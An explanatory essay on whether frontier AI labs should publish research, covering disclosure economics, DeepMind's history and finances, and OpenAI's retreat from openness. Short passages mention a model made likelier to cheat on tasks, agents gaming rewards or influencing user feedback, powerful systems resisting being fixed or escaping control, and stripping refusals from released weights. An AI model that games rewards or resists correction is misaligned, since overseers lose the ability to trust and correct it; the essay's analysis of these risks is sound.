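# Whether frontier AI labs should publish their research

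## What AI labs can publish and why they might

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their researchers come from a field with a strong tradition of open publication, but the labs now hold back much of what they learn. Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. The developers of several of the largest systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose the training code, model size, dataset size or training time. Critics say this harms science and public oversight, while the labs cite competition and the risk of misuse as reasons for withholding research.

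When a lab finishes a piece of research, it can publish everything at once, publish part of it, wait, or never publish it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divided this choice into what to release, when, and to whom. For instance, a lab that finds a weakness in widely used software might send the full details to the people who can fix it and give the public a summary months later. They also noted that complete openness had never been the default, and that even in 2019 few researchers or labs always published a system that others could run.

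### What a lab can make public

Suppose a lab discovers a change to its training procedure that brings a model to the same level of ability with half the computing. At a minimum, it could publish the result without the method. A rival would then know that the saving is possible and worth looking for, which is useful because much research effort goes into approaches that fail. A critic could do little to test the claim. A regulator who uses the amount of computing to estimate a model's power would learn that this measure has become less reliable. Someone who wanted to misuse AI would gain almost nothing.

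A method paper goes further and explains the change in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The rival can then get the same saving after some weeks of engineering. The critic can ask whether the lab compared its new procedure with a properly tuned version of the old one, and the regulator can estimate how many other developers will soon be able to afford such a model. The misuser still needs skill and a great deal of computing power, though half as much as before.

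Adding the code removes guesswork for all of them. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier replication study in which six of seven papers that shared both code and data were reproduced, but only five of fifteen that shared data alone. The samples are tiny, though the gap is wide. With the training data, a critic can check whether test questions leaked into the training set and inflated the result, and a regulator can look for private or copyrighted material. A rival avoids the work of collecting the data, and a misuser can search them for anything hazardous.

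The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. Misusers benefit most, because they can skip the expensive initial training and remove the model's refusals with a little more training. Critics and regulators also benefit, because they can test the model without asking permission. A rival gets a strong model but not the method for training it, because it cannot tell from the weights how the lab halved its costs.

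Releasing weights and publishing research are separate acts, and labs often do one without the other. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI and much of the industry kept both their weights and their training procedures secret from GPT-3 onwards. Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China released weights. A developer that releases weights can still be opaque in other ways. Stanford (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and rated DeepSeek and Meta, both known for releasing weights, as quite opaque. The scores also cover matters such as energy use, on which DeepSeek disclosed nothing, so a company can score poorly and still publish informative papers on its methods.

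The lab could also publish measurements of what the cheaper model can do. These would show rivals how far behind they are, show misusers which model is worth the effort, help regulators decide whether to step in, and give critics figures to test. Finally, suppose the new procedure makes the model more likely to cheat on its tasks. Publishing that safety finding would warn rivals against the same mistake and give regulators a question to ask every other developer. It would also show misusers where the model is weak and critics what to look for in the next one. A lab has little reason to report failures, such as a list of changes that saved nothing, because doing so mainly spares rivals the cost of trying the same changes.

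Companies are also selective in what they publish about safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six universities. The companies' work increasingly focused on testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) before release, rather than on what happens once people use the product.

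### Channels and the checking behind them

The quickest formal channel is a preprint server, a public website where researchers post papers before peer review. Moderators screen for topic and form, but nobody certifies that the results are right.

Publishing at a conference adds peer review. AI conferences play much of the role that journals play in other fields, and the five leading ones published 12,026 papers in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes two experiments at one of them, NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021. The organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Acceptance is therefore a noisy signal of quality, and reviewers do not usually rerun a paper's experiments.

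Conference papers have nonetheless become easier to check. Coakley and colleagues used language models to classify 56,800 papers from the five conferences and found that the share of experimental papers offering both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Formal rules seem to explain little of the increase. The conferences began to introduce reproducibility checklists in 2019, but the improvement had already begun and did not reliably speed up afterwards.

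The share of papers with at least one company author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, but the remaining company papers have been more fully documented than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that firms may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them an edge. If so, the rising figures reflect research that companies can publish without losing an advantage, and they would not include a method like the imagined one.

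Journals are slower, since peer review can take months or even years. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, observes in a Chinese news report that many AI companies prefer blog posts and technical reports (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, "More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). Ghosh thinks the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work.

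With a new model, a lab usually issues a system card, a document that reports the model's tested abilities and risks, mostly without saying how the lab built it. The lab chooses what to include, and there is reason to be cautious about the scores it reports. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, and that version differed substantially from the one it released. Outside evaluators often report much lower scores than developers, but they depend on access, which can come with conditions. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators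 publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over what such evaluators may publish.

A company can post research on its own site or on social media without anyone outside checking it first. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a tweet a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra (Hammersley, *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, 2026). A post like this can be good enough for a counterexample, because other mathematicians can check it by calculation. It would not be enough for the cheaper training procedure, because checking that means training a model.

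### Why a firm would give knowledge away

Any number of labs can use the cheaper procedure at once without using it up. Economists call such a good non-rival, and they call it a public good if its owner also cannot keep others from using it. Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that passing on information costs almost nothing, so society gets the most from an existing discovery when everyone can use it for free. But free use gives nobody a reason to pay for the discovery in the first place.

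Suppose the research costs $100 million and the resulting method saves each of five labs $40 million. The total savings are $200 million, so the research is worth doing. But a lab that funds it and publishes immediately saves only $40 million, and so loses $60 million. A lab that keeps the method secret also loses money unless its lead over the others brings in at least $60 million in extra profit. If it does, the research goes ahead, but the other four labs miss out on $160 million in savings. In Arrow's analysis, society underuses an idea to the extent that a firm succeeds in keeping the gains from it.

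Benefits that others get without paying are called spillovers, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes firms that "free-ride" on them. Selling the idea does not solve the problem because, as Arrow pointed out, a buyer cannot judge what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Patents help more in some industries than in others. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, whom 许 also cites, contrasts drug companies, which can publish a finding and still protect it, with AI companies, which get little in return for disclosure. People often cite Google's 2017 paper on the architecture used in today's language models as a warning, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody pays it for them.

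Arrow expected firms to underinvest most in basic research because its results are used mainly in other people's research, and an owner can hardly charge for that use. He concluded that governments or other bodies outside the profit system would have to fund it. Richard Nelson had reached similar conclusions in 1959. Looking back in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) mainly emphasized that progress needs many people trying competing ideas, since nobody can know in advance which route to a better technology will work, and that they can do so only if the underlying science is open to them. He also thought basic research was better done in universities and public laboratories than in companies, because they have stronger reasons to publish in full.

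On this reasoning, a profit-seeking lab should publish very little, and many AI companies do. 许 describes a study in which John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team examined 317 AI start-ups that had reached valuations of more than $1 billion. Over half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI alone accounted for nearly 40% of the citations in the dataset, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, so it understates what these firms disclose. Still, a few companies have published a great deal, which the profit reasoning above doesn't explain.

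One reason for AI labs to publish is to attract researchers. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described a norm among scientists that findings belong to the community, which he called "communism" and contrasted with secrecy. Under this norm, a scientist's only claim to a discovery is the recognition it brings, which depends on publication. Merton considered the norm incompatible with treating technology as private property, and a company that hires scientists takes on that conflict. Researchers prefer employers that let them publish, as Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, partly because papers build their standing with peers and future employers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry, so labs have many such researchers to attract. This incentive to publish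 presumably weakens if every leading lab stops publishing at once, or if salaries rise enough to make up for the lost papers.

A second motive is learning from others. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. Firms gain this ability largely by doing related research themselves. A lab that had never worked on training efficiency would struggle to use even a clear paper on it from a rival. Firms may therefore pay for basic research even when most of the findings leak out, because it lets them act quickly on others' advances. The earlier *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) showed that, for this reason, spillovers could raise an industry's research spending, contrary to the traditional result. Cohen and Levinthal could examine four industries separately,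 and in two of them (chemicals and electrical equipment) research spending was higher where spillovers were larger.

Absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside research, explains why a firm does its own research even when the results leak, but does not directly explain why it would publish them on purpose. Firms have a reason to publish because the people best able to absorb outside work are active researchers, who want to publish and who learn a good deal by trading results with colleagues elsewhere. A firm can also profit more directly from publishing when it sells a complement, a product that becomes more valuable as the published technology spreads.

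### The arguments for and against publishing everything

Advocates of full publication argue first that it guards against error and fraud. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to scrutiny by fellow experts, not to the virtue of scientists, and Ioannidis was among the first to question the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, the blood-testing company that later proved fraudulent. Advocates add Nelson's point that a field moves faster when many people can build on each result. Withholding research can also leave control over AI with a few wealthy groups and nations, a risk that Whittlestone and Ovadya weigh against the risk of misuse. And a regulator can hardly hold a company to account on evidence that the company itself selects. However, outsiders can check published work only if they have the means. If repeating an experiment takes a frontier lab's computing power,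 publishing the method may not get it checked any sooner.

Opponents reply that publishing some results gives a capability to people who will use it to do harm, and that even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare. That argument is strong when defenders can act on early warning, but weak when another group is about to release the same thing. Open methods also keep rivals close together, and a lab with a close rival may skimp on safety. Secrecy is not a sure remedy, because research that companies keep to themselves may also speed up the development of dangerous models, as Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues. Arrow's objection is that a firm that gives away its discoveries will fund fewer of them. If he is right, the record should show that labs that publish their best methods find the next ones harder to finance, unless talent, reputation or a head start makes up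 for the loss.

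## DeepMind: general-purpose learning agents as a long-term project

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual work at least as well as people. It lost nearly £500 million in each of 2018 and 2019, and it described its best-known systems in papers that rivals could read. Its parent company had advertising income to spend and kept funding it, although on Arrow's reasoning such a firm should have struggled to pay for its next discovery.

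### What the founders set out to build

Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy and game designer who had turned to neuroscience, met Shane Legg at University College London in 2009. Legg had written a prize-winning thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence", according to TIME. The two founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis.

Hassabis first presented the company's approach at a conference in August 2010. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis dismissed the two usual routes to AGI. In the 1980s and 1990s, programmers had tried to write down the rules of thought, with poor results. Other researchers were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which was like examining transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. Hassabis wanted to build the brain's general methods of learning into software.

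DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. IBTimes UK reported that Hassabis later called the effort an "Apollo Programme" for AI, which would use general-purpose learning machines. In its accounts for 2018, DeepMind described the aim more exactly as creating programs that learn to handle any complex problem without being taught how.

Most of the field instead built a separate system for each problem. Such systems depend on what their designers already know. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, contained years of engineers' work on chess, and little of it helped with anything else. Hassabis said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that he mainly wanted AGI for science. When a scientific problem is unsolved, designers don't have the knowledge to build in. A system that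 learns for itself might find an answer that its makers lack, and they could then use it on the next problem.

### A measure of general intelligence

Legg had a more theoretical reason to care about generality. He and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, had worked out what it would mean for one machine to be more intelligent than another. Their paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

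The agent can be anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. This is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in every environment at 1, so an agent's expected total always lies between 0 and 1.

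Combining the results is harder, because there are infinitely many environments and no way to count them all equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight. They measured the complexity of an environment, K, as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

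where V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward stays within the cap.

They justified the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one to bet on. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. An agent that bets on simple patterns will do well in simple environments, so it will score well on the measure.

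Suppose that only two environments exist. The simple one takes 2 bits to describe, so its weight is 0.25. The complex one takes 5 bits, so its weight is about 0.031. A specialist expects a reward of 0.1 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the complex one, while a generalist expects 0.8 and 0.3. Both average 0.55, but their scores on the measure are far apart:

- Specialist: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.03125 × 1.0 ≈ 0.056
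- Generalist: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.3 ≈ 0.209

Legg and Hutter reached the same conclusion about Deep Blue. They compared it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it has seen, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best. The learner gets the higher score, even though Deep Blue would easily beat it at chess, because it can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

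Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score on this measure, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, arguing that people trying to build general intelligence need a reliable way to measure progress. K also depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. *Universal Intelligence* argues that switching between reasonable languages changes K by only a small constant, but small constants matter in the toy example, where a language that swapped the two lengths would put the specialist ahead by 0.253 to 0.100.

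*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection seems right if the measure is supposed to guide investment. Predicting a protein's shape is complicated, so it would get a tiny weight, however valuable the answer is. The measure includes generality in its definition of intelligence, so a funder cannot use it to judge whether one general learner will be worth more than a hundred specialized systems.

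### Atari and AlphaZero

DeepMind started with games, where a program can practise quickly, its mistakes do no harm and the score can serve as the reward. In O'Reilly's interview *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis called games "just our training domain" for algorithms he wanted to apply to real problems.

In 2013 DeepMind published a paper on an agent that learned to play 1980s Atari games, and a fuller version followed in *Nature* in 2015. The agent, called DQN (deep Q-network), received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible moves. For each move, a neural network estimated how many points the agent would go on to win. After making a move, the agent compared its estimate with the points it had just won plus its new estimate of what was still to come, and adjusted the network to shrink the gap. It also stored its past play and repeatedly trained on random samples of it.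 Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance fell severely without this replay.

DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games. DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of them, and in more than half it scored over 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it.

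Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent that could go from raw pixels to actions on many hard tasks. DeepMind used the same design for all 49 games but trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that had learned one game could not play another well.

AlphaZero followed in 2017 and applied one learning method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had begun by studying human games, but AlphaZero started with only the rules. Its network suggested promising moves in a position and estimated who would win. A search then explored where those moves led and usually found better ones. As the program played against itself, its makers trained the network to predict both the moves the search preferred and the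 eventual winner, which made the next round of search stronger. By Hodson's account, it was the best chess player ever after nine hours of self-play. David Silver, who led the work at DeepMind, and Sutton credit it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) with fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go, and note that it kept improving with larger networks, more practice and more time to think. AlphaZero still needed a separately trained network for each game.

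Newer systems have since superseded both. By 2020 a newer agent had succeeded in 57 Atari games, according to *Learning to Play*, using an added controller that adjusted how it learned in each one. Language models are much more general still, because a single trained model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents without new training for each task.

### The case for a long horizon

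The economic argument for a general learner is that its development cost can be spread over many uses. Suppose a specialized system costs $60 million per problem, while a general learner costs $1 billion to develop and $10 million to apply to each problem. At 20 problems, both approaches cost $1.2 billion. At 100 problems, the specialized systems cost $6 billion and the general learner costs $2 billion.

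If the learner also carries knowledge from one task to the next, each new problem takes less training than the last. DeepMind's game-playing agents had not achieved this, and neither had OpenAI's when it launched Universe, a collection of games and other software for training agents, in 2016. According to bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform*, OpenAI's researchers admitted that their agents did not carry experience over to new tasks. They had to start each agent from scratch and let it make random moves through tens of millions of trials. For most of the 2010s, researchers could only hope that general agents would transfer knowledge between tasks and so need much less training.

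OpenAI was nonetheless making much the same bet on general-purpose learning agents. In a statement of its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) planned a robot for basic housework, an agent that could carry out complex tasks from instructions in ordinary language, and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games. It also wanted to develop general learning algorithms while solving these problems. Its other goal was to measure progress by how well an agent achieves "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments". This wording is close to Legg and Hutter's, except that it specifies the user's goal.

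Delay makes a general learner less valuable to investors. To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 39 cents today, so a general learner that takes ten years longer than a set of special systems has to bring in about 2.6 times as much to match their value today. It also earns little in the meantime. A lab could support itself by selling early products, but its researchers would then spend much of their time on whatever customers wanted that year. Hassabis told Fortune that he managed a distant goal by choosing intermediate targets that were ambitious in themselves, such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. These targets showed whether the research was heading in the right direction but did not fund it.

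### Who paid

DeepMind's early funding included £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. In its accounts for 2013, DeepMind (2014) reported a loss of £6.6 million and £32 million in cash, enough for almost five more years at that rate. It did not urgently need a buyer, and Hodson writes that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Hassabis told Fortune that he sold to Google mostly for its computing power, and he turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg. According to one of Hodson's sources, the terms gave an ethics board control of any future AGI, so that Google could not take over the AGI unilaterally.

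The losses then grew quickly. City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reported that staff costs nearly doubled in 2018, to £400 million, and that DeepMind owed £883 million to Alphabet, Google's parent. Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reported that Google's Irish unit had waived the debt, a £1.1 billion loan, along with the interest.

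| Year | Turnover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | loss of £302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | loss of £470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | loss of £477 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | profit of £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | profit of £174 million |

(Hodson gives a smaller loss for 2017, £282 million.)

DeepMind's later profits do not show that the long project paid off. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes the whole turnover as payment from other companies in the group for research and development. Google in effect decides what DeepMind earns, and Google LLC had also promised in writing to support it for at least another year. The accounts are good evidence that Google was willing to pay for the research, but not of what the research was worth, because no outside customer set the price.

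Dependence on one funder also puts a lab's independence at risk. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and began reporting directly to Google's chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes engineers who saw this as a further loss of independence. Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

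### Objections to the general-agent programme

Critics of the programme can point out that narrow systems produce useful results sooner. DeepMind's record partly supports them. Its most celebrated scientific result, AlphaFold, only predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis told Fortune that over 3 million researchers use it, and it won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He credits the time and resources that Google gave DeepMind to work on deep scientific problems. A company that had to show a profit each year might well have stopped before AlphaFold worked. That is an argument for patient funding, but it doesn't show that the money had to go into general agents.

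The practical benefits to Google are also hard to establish. DeepMind said in 2016 that its algorithms had saved 40% on cooling Google's data centres. Some insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown because Google had long used algorithms for this purpose.

A more damaging objection is that general ability came from a different approach. Silver and Sutton, two of the strongest advocates of reinforcement learning, largely concede this. Game-playing agents learned in closed simulations with clear rewards, and they never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models did, because human writing contains examples of an enormous range of tasks. As a result, researchers largely dropped learning from experience. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models had changed something fundamental, because people now knew how to build models with some understanding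 of what is going on. Google's other AI team, Google Brain, developed the architecture behind these models while working inside the consumer company that DeepMind had tried to keep at a distance.

DeepMind's founders were right that a single general system would be worth having, but mostly wrong about how the first one would be built. Silver and Sutton reply that the field lost something when it changed course, because a system that imitates people cannot easily discover what people don't know. Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning to language models, which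 supports the view that experience matters. But AlphaProof and the language models all began with human data, so they offer little support for training without it.

AlphaZero could only play board games, whose rules fixed what counted as winning. An agent that pursues reward across the whole world is also harder to control, because it can find ways of getting reward that nobody intended. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user shape the reward, so that a small amount of human feedback steers a large amount of independent learning. If someone asks for help getting fit, for example, a neural network could combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and revise the combination if the person reports being unhappy with the results.

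This would catch mistakes that the user notices and can still undo, but it offers less protection against other mistakes. Silver and Sutton want to move away from human judges because judges fail to recognise good strategies that are unfamiliar to them. Users may likewise fail to recognise an unfamiliar bad strategy, at least until it has done harm. An agent might also learn to influence what users report.

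### The new long-horizon labs

Silver has left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company aims to build what it calls a superlearner, which "discovers all knowledge from its own experience" (*Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*). Huang and Lin, partners at the investment firm Sequoia, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will do without pre-training, the stage in which language models learn from human text. This is a purer version of DeepMind's original bet, and riskier than AlphaProof. DeepMind needed £2 million to get started. Fortune (2026) reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, in Europe's largest-ever seed round, from investors who valued it at $5 billion.

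Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, also has a single distant goal. Its funding is much larger, though reports differ on the total. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites an estimate by The Economist of $8 billion after the chipmaker Nvidia invested $5 billion in 2026. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* says that SSI had raised around $7 billion before that investment, which would bring the total to about $12 billion. When Nvidia invested, SSI had not released a product or published research on the technology it was building. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that a product might be close.

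Other well-known researchers have made similar moves, including Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 such labs founded in two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, so private investors are evidently willing to fund research without one. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

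### Why a long project first favoured publishing

Publishing carried little commercial risk for DeepMind in its early years. It had no product whose customers a rival could win over with the same method, and a better Atari player would not improve a competing search engine. The benefits outweighed the risk because DeepMind recruited from universities, where careers depend on publishing, and Hassabis wanted it to combine the drive of a start-up with the brains of the best universities.

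Papers also let outsiders judge a company that had nothing to sell. The first Atari paper, published shortly before Google bought DeepMind, gave experts something to examine. It cannot have been the only reason for the purchase, since Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating. After the sale, public success helped DeepMind inside Google. Hodson describes its careful unveiling of new results as a way to show Alphabet's leaders its worth while it was losing money. A televised match could attract attention without a paper, but a detailed paper let other scientists confirm the achievement.

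DeepMind was never completely open. By 2019, some researchers were complaining to Hodson about having to get through layers of internal approval before submitting a paper. The company worried that the prospect of AGI might frighten the public, and Hodson thought that too much secrecy could weaken its employees' loyalty.

Publishing became commercially riskier once DeepMind's research fed directly into products. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to work on its Gemini models, and Hassabis now calls the combined lab the "engine room" of Google. A method paper from that lab can help a competitor improve its chatbot within months. Google later tightened the limits on what its researchers could publish.

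SSI had no product to protect when Nvidia invested, yet it had published nothing about its technology. It could rely on Sutskever's reputation to attract money, and Nvidia said it had received rare access to SSI's research before investing. A lab that can show its results privately to an investor has less need to publish them. SSI also has far more rivals that could immediately use a published method than DeepMind had in 2013.

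## OpenAI: from a promise to publish to closed methods, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI also had nothing to sell when it started in December 2015, and its founders made openness part of its purpose. By 2023 it was withholding almost everything about how it built its best model. Within weeks of the launch, at least one founder already expected a change of this kind. OpenAI has given different reasons for it at different times.

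### What the founders promised

In its founding announcement, OpenAI called itself a non-profit that would create value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and it would share any patents with the world.

That wording commits OpenAI to less than people tend to remember. OpenAI said it would encourage its staff to publish, but it did not promise to publish any particular result. The pledge on patents was firmer but did little to constrain OpenAI, because a company can keep a method to itself by not patenting it.

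Sam Altman, who co-chaired OpenAI with Elon Musk, went much further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's technology could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it to, but that OpenAI would open-source it so that Google would not be the only one able to use it. He said OpenAI would do the same with everything else it made. This promise covered finished systems as well as papers, and he made no exception for dangerous ones.

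In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message.

Musk argued that openness would also make people safer. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him saying that the best defence against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Nobody could stop a group from abusing a system far more capable than any other, but if very many people had comparable systems, the well-meaning majority could contain the rest, much as Altman thought people already contain criminals.

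This works only if defence can keep up with attack. A thousand people with good AI systems may be able to repair software faster than one attacker can break it, but they can't easily undo the release of a new virus. By 2026 Altman was more cautious, writing that very capable models might make it easier to create a pathogen and that society would need countermeasures. Musk was also arguing for people to have AI, which is different from reading about it. A published training method gives AI only to those who can pay for the computers, so someone could accept his argument and still prefer a cheap, widely available product to a method paper.

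### The careful developer and the careless one

Within a week of the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?*. He imagined two developers. "Dr. Good" understands that a badly designed AI could escape human control, so he tests his system until he is confident in it. "Dr. Amoral" just wants to finish first, and he has the advantage because testing takes time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join the careful side and build a large enough lead to leave time for testing, but they would lose that lead if they published what they found.

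Withholding research changes which team finishes first only when the careful team's lead is longer than the time it needs for safety work. In an invented example, a careful team needs five years to work out how to build a powerful system and three more to make it safe, while a careless team working alone needs nine. The careful team wins if it keeps its methods secret. But if it publishes in year five and its rival needs only a year to build from the paper, the careless system arrives in year six, two years before the careful team finishes its safety work. If the careless team could have built the system alone in seven years, it would have won anyway, and secrecy would have delayed it by only one year. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this kind of race formally in 2013.

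Alexander's conclusion also depends on two conditions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or months, so it matters enormously who gets there first. He thought this plausible because evolution took far longer to produce early humans than to get from them to modern ones. The second is that powerful systems are hard to control. Google can fix Google Maps if it sends a driver towards a cliff, but a more capable system might resist being fixed. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach would make sense if progress were slow and control easy, because the main worry would then be who owned the systems.

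Alexander was less persuasive on the worry about concentrated power. He compared a dominant AI company to Microsoft in the 1990s, expected governments to break up any firm that grew too strong, and thought that even a world run by Google was a minor evil next to extinction. That comparison settles the matter only if openness makes extinction considerably more likely, which depends again on his two conditions. Others who shared his fears have since given more weight to concentrated power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, admits in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that he had not taken it seriously enough, and now expects that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse such power. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Alexander's later blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that downloadable models might keep people from becoming "corporate serfs" but would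 also help criminals.

The 2015 essay also skips over the difference between publishing research and handing over a working system. In its scenario, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans, puts them in his supercomputer and flips a switch. Real method papers leave a good deal of engineering undone, and early ones describe harmless systems. A lab could therefore publish its early work and stop later. Alexander seems to have seen this possibility, because he ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

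### The emails of 2 January 2016

Demis Hassabis read the essay and emailed it to Musk. Musk and Altman had been praising open-source AI in interviews, and Hassabis warned that it was no "panacea" for safety and might well increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the email and the replies. The exchange later became defence exhibit DX 516 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the court admitted it on 30 April 2026, according to a collection of the trial exhibits on Hugging Face.

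Hassabis was hardly neutral, since he ran the lab that OpenAI had been set up to rival and both labs were hiring from the same small group of researchers. But DeepMind was publishing its own methods at the time, so he presumably objected to treating open-sourcing everything as a safety plan, not to publication in general.

Musk forwarded the email, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered the same day. He fairly restated, and did not dispute, Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that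 sharing everything was definitely right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", with Altman and their co-founder Greg Brockman copied in.

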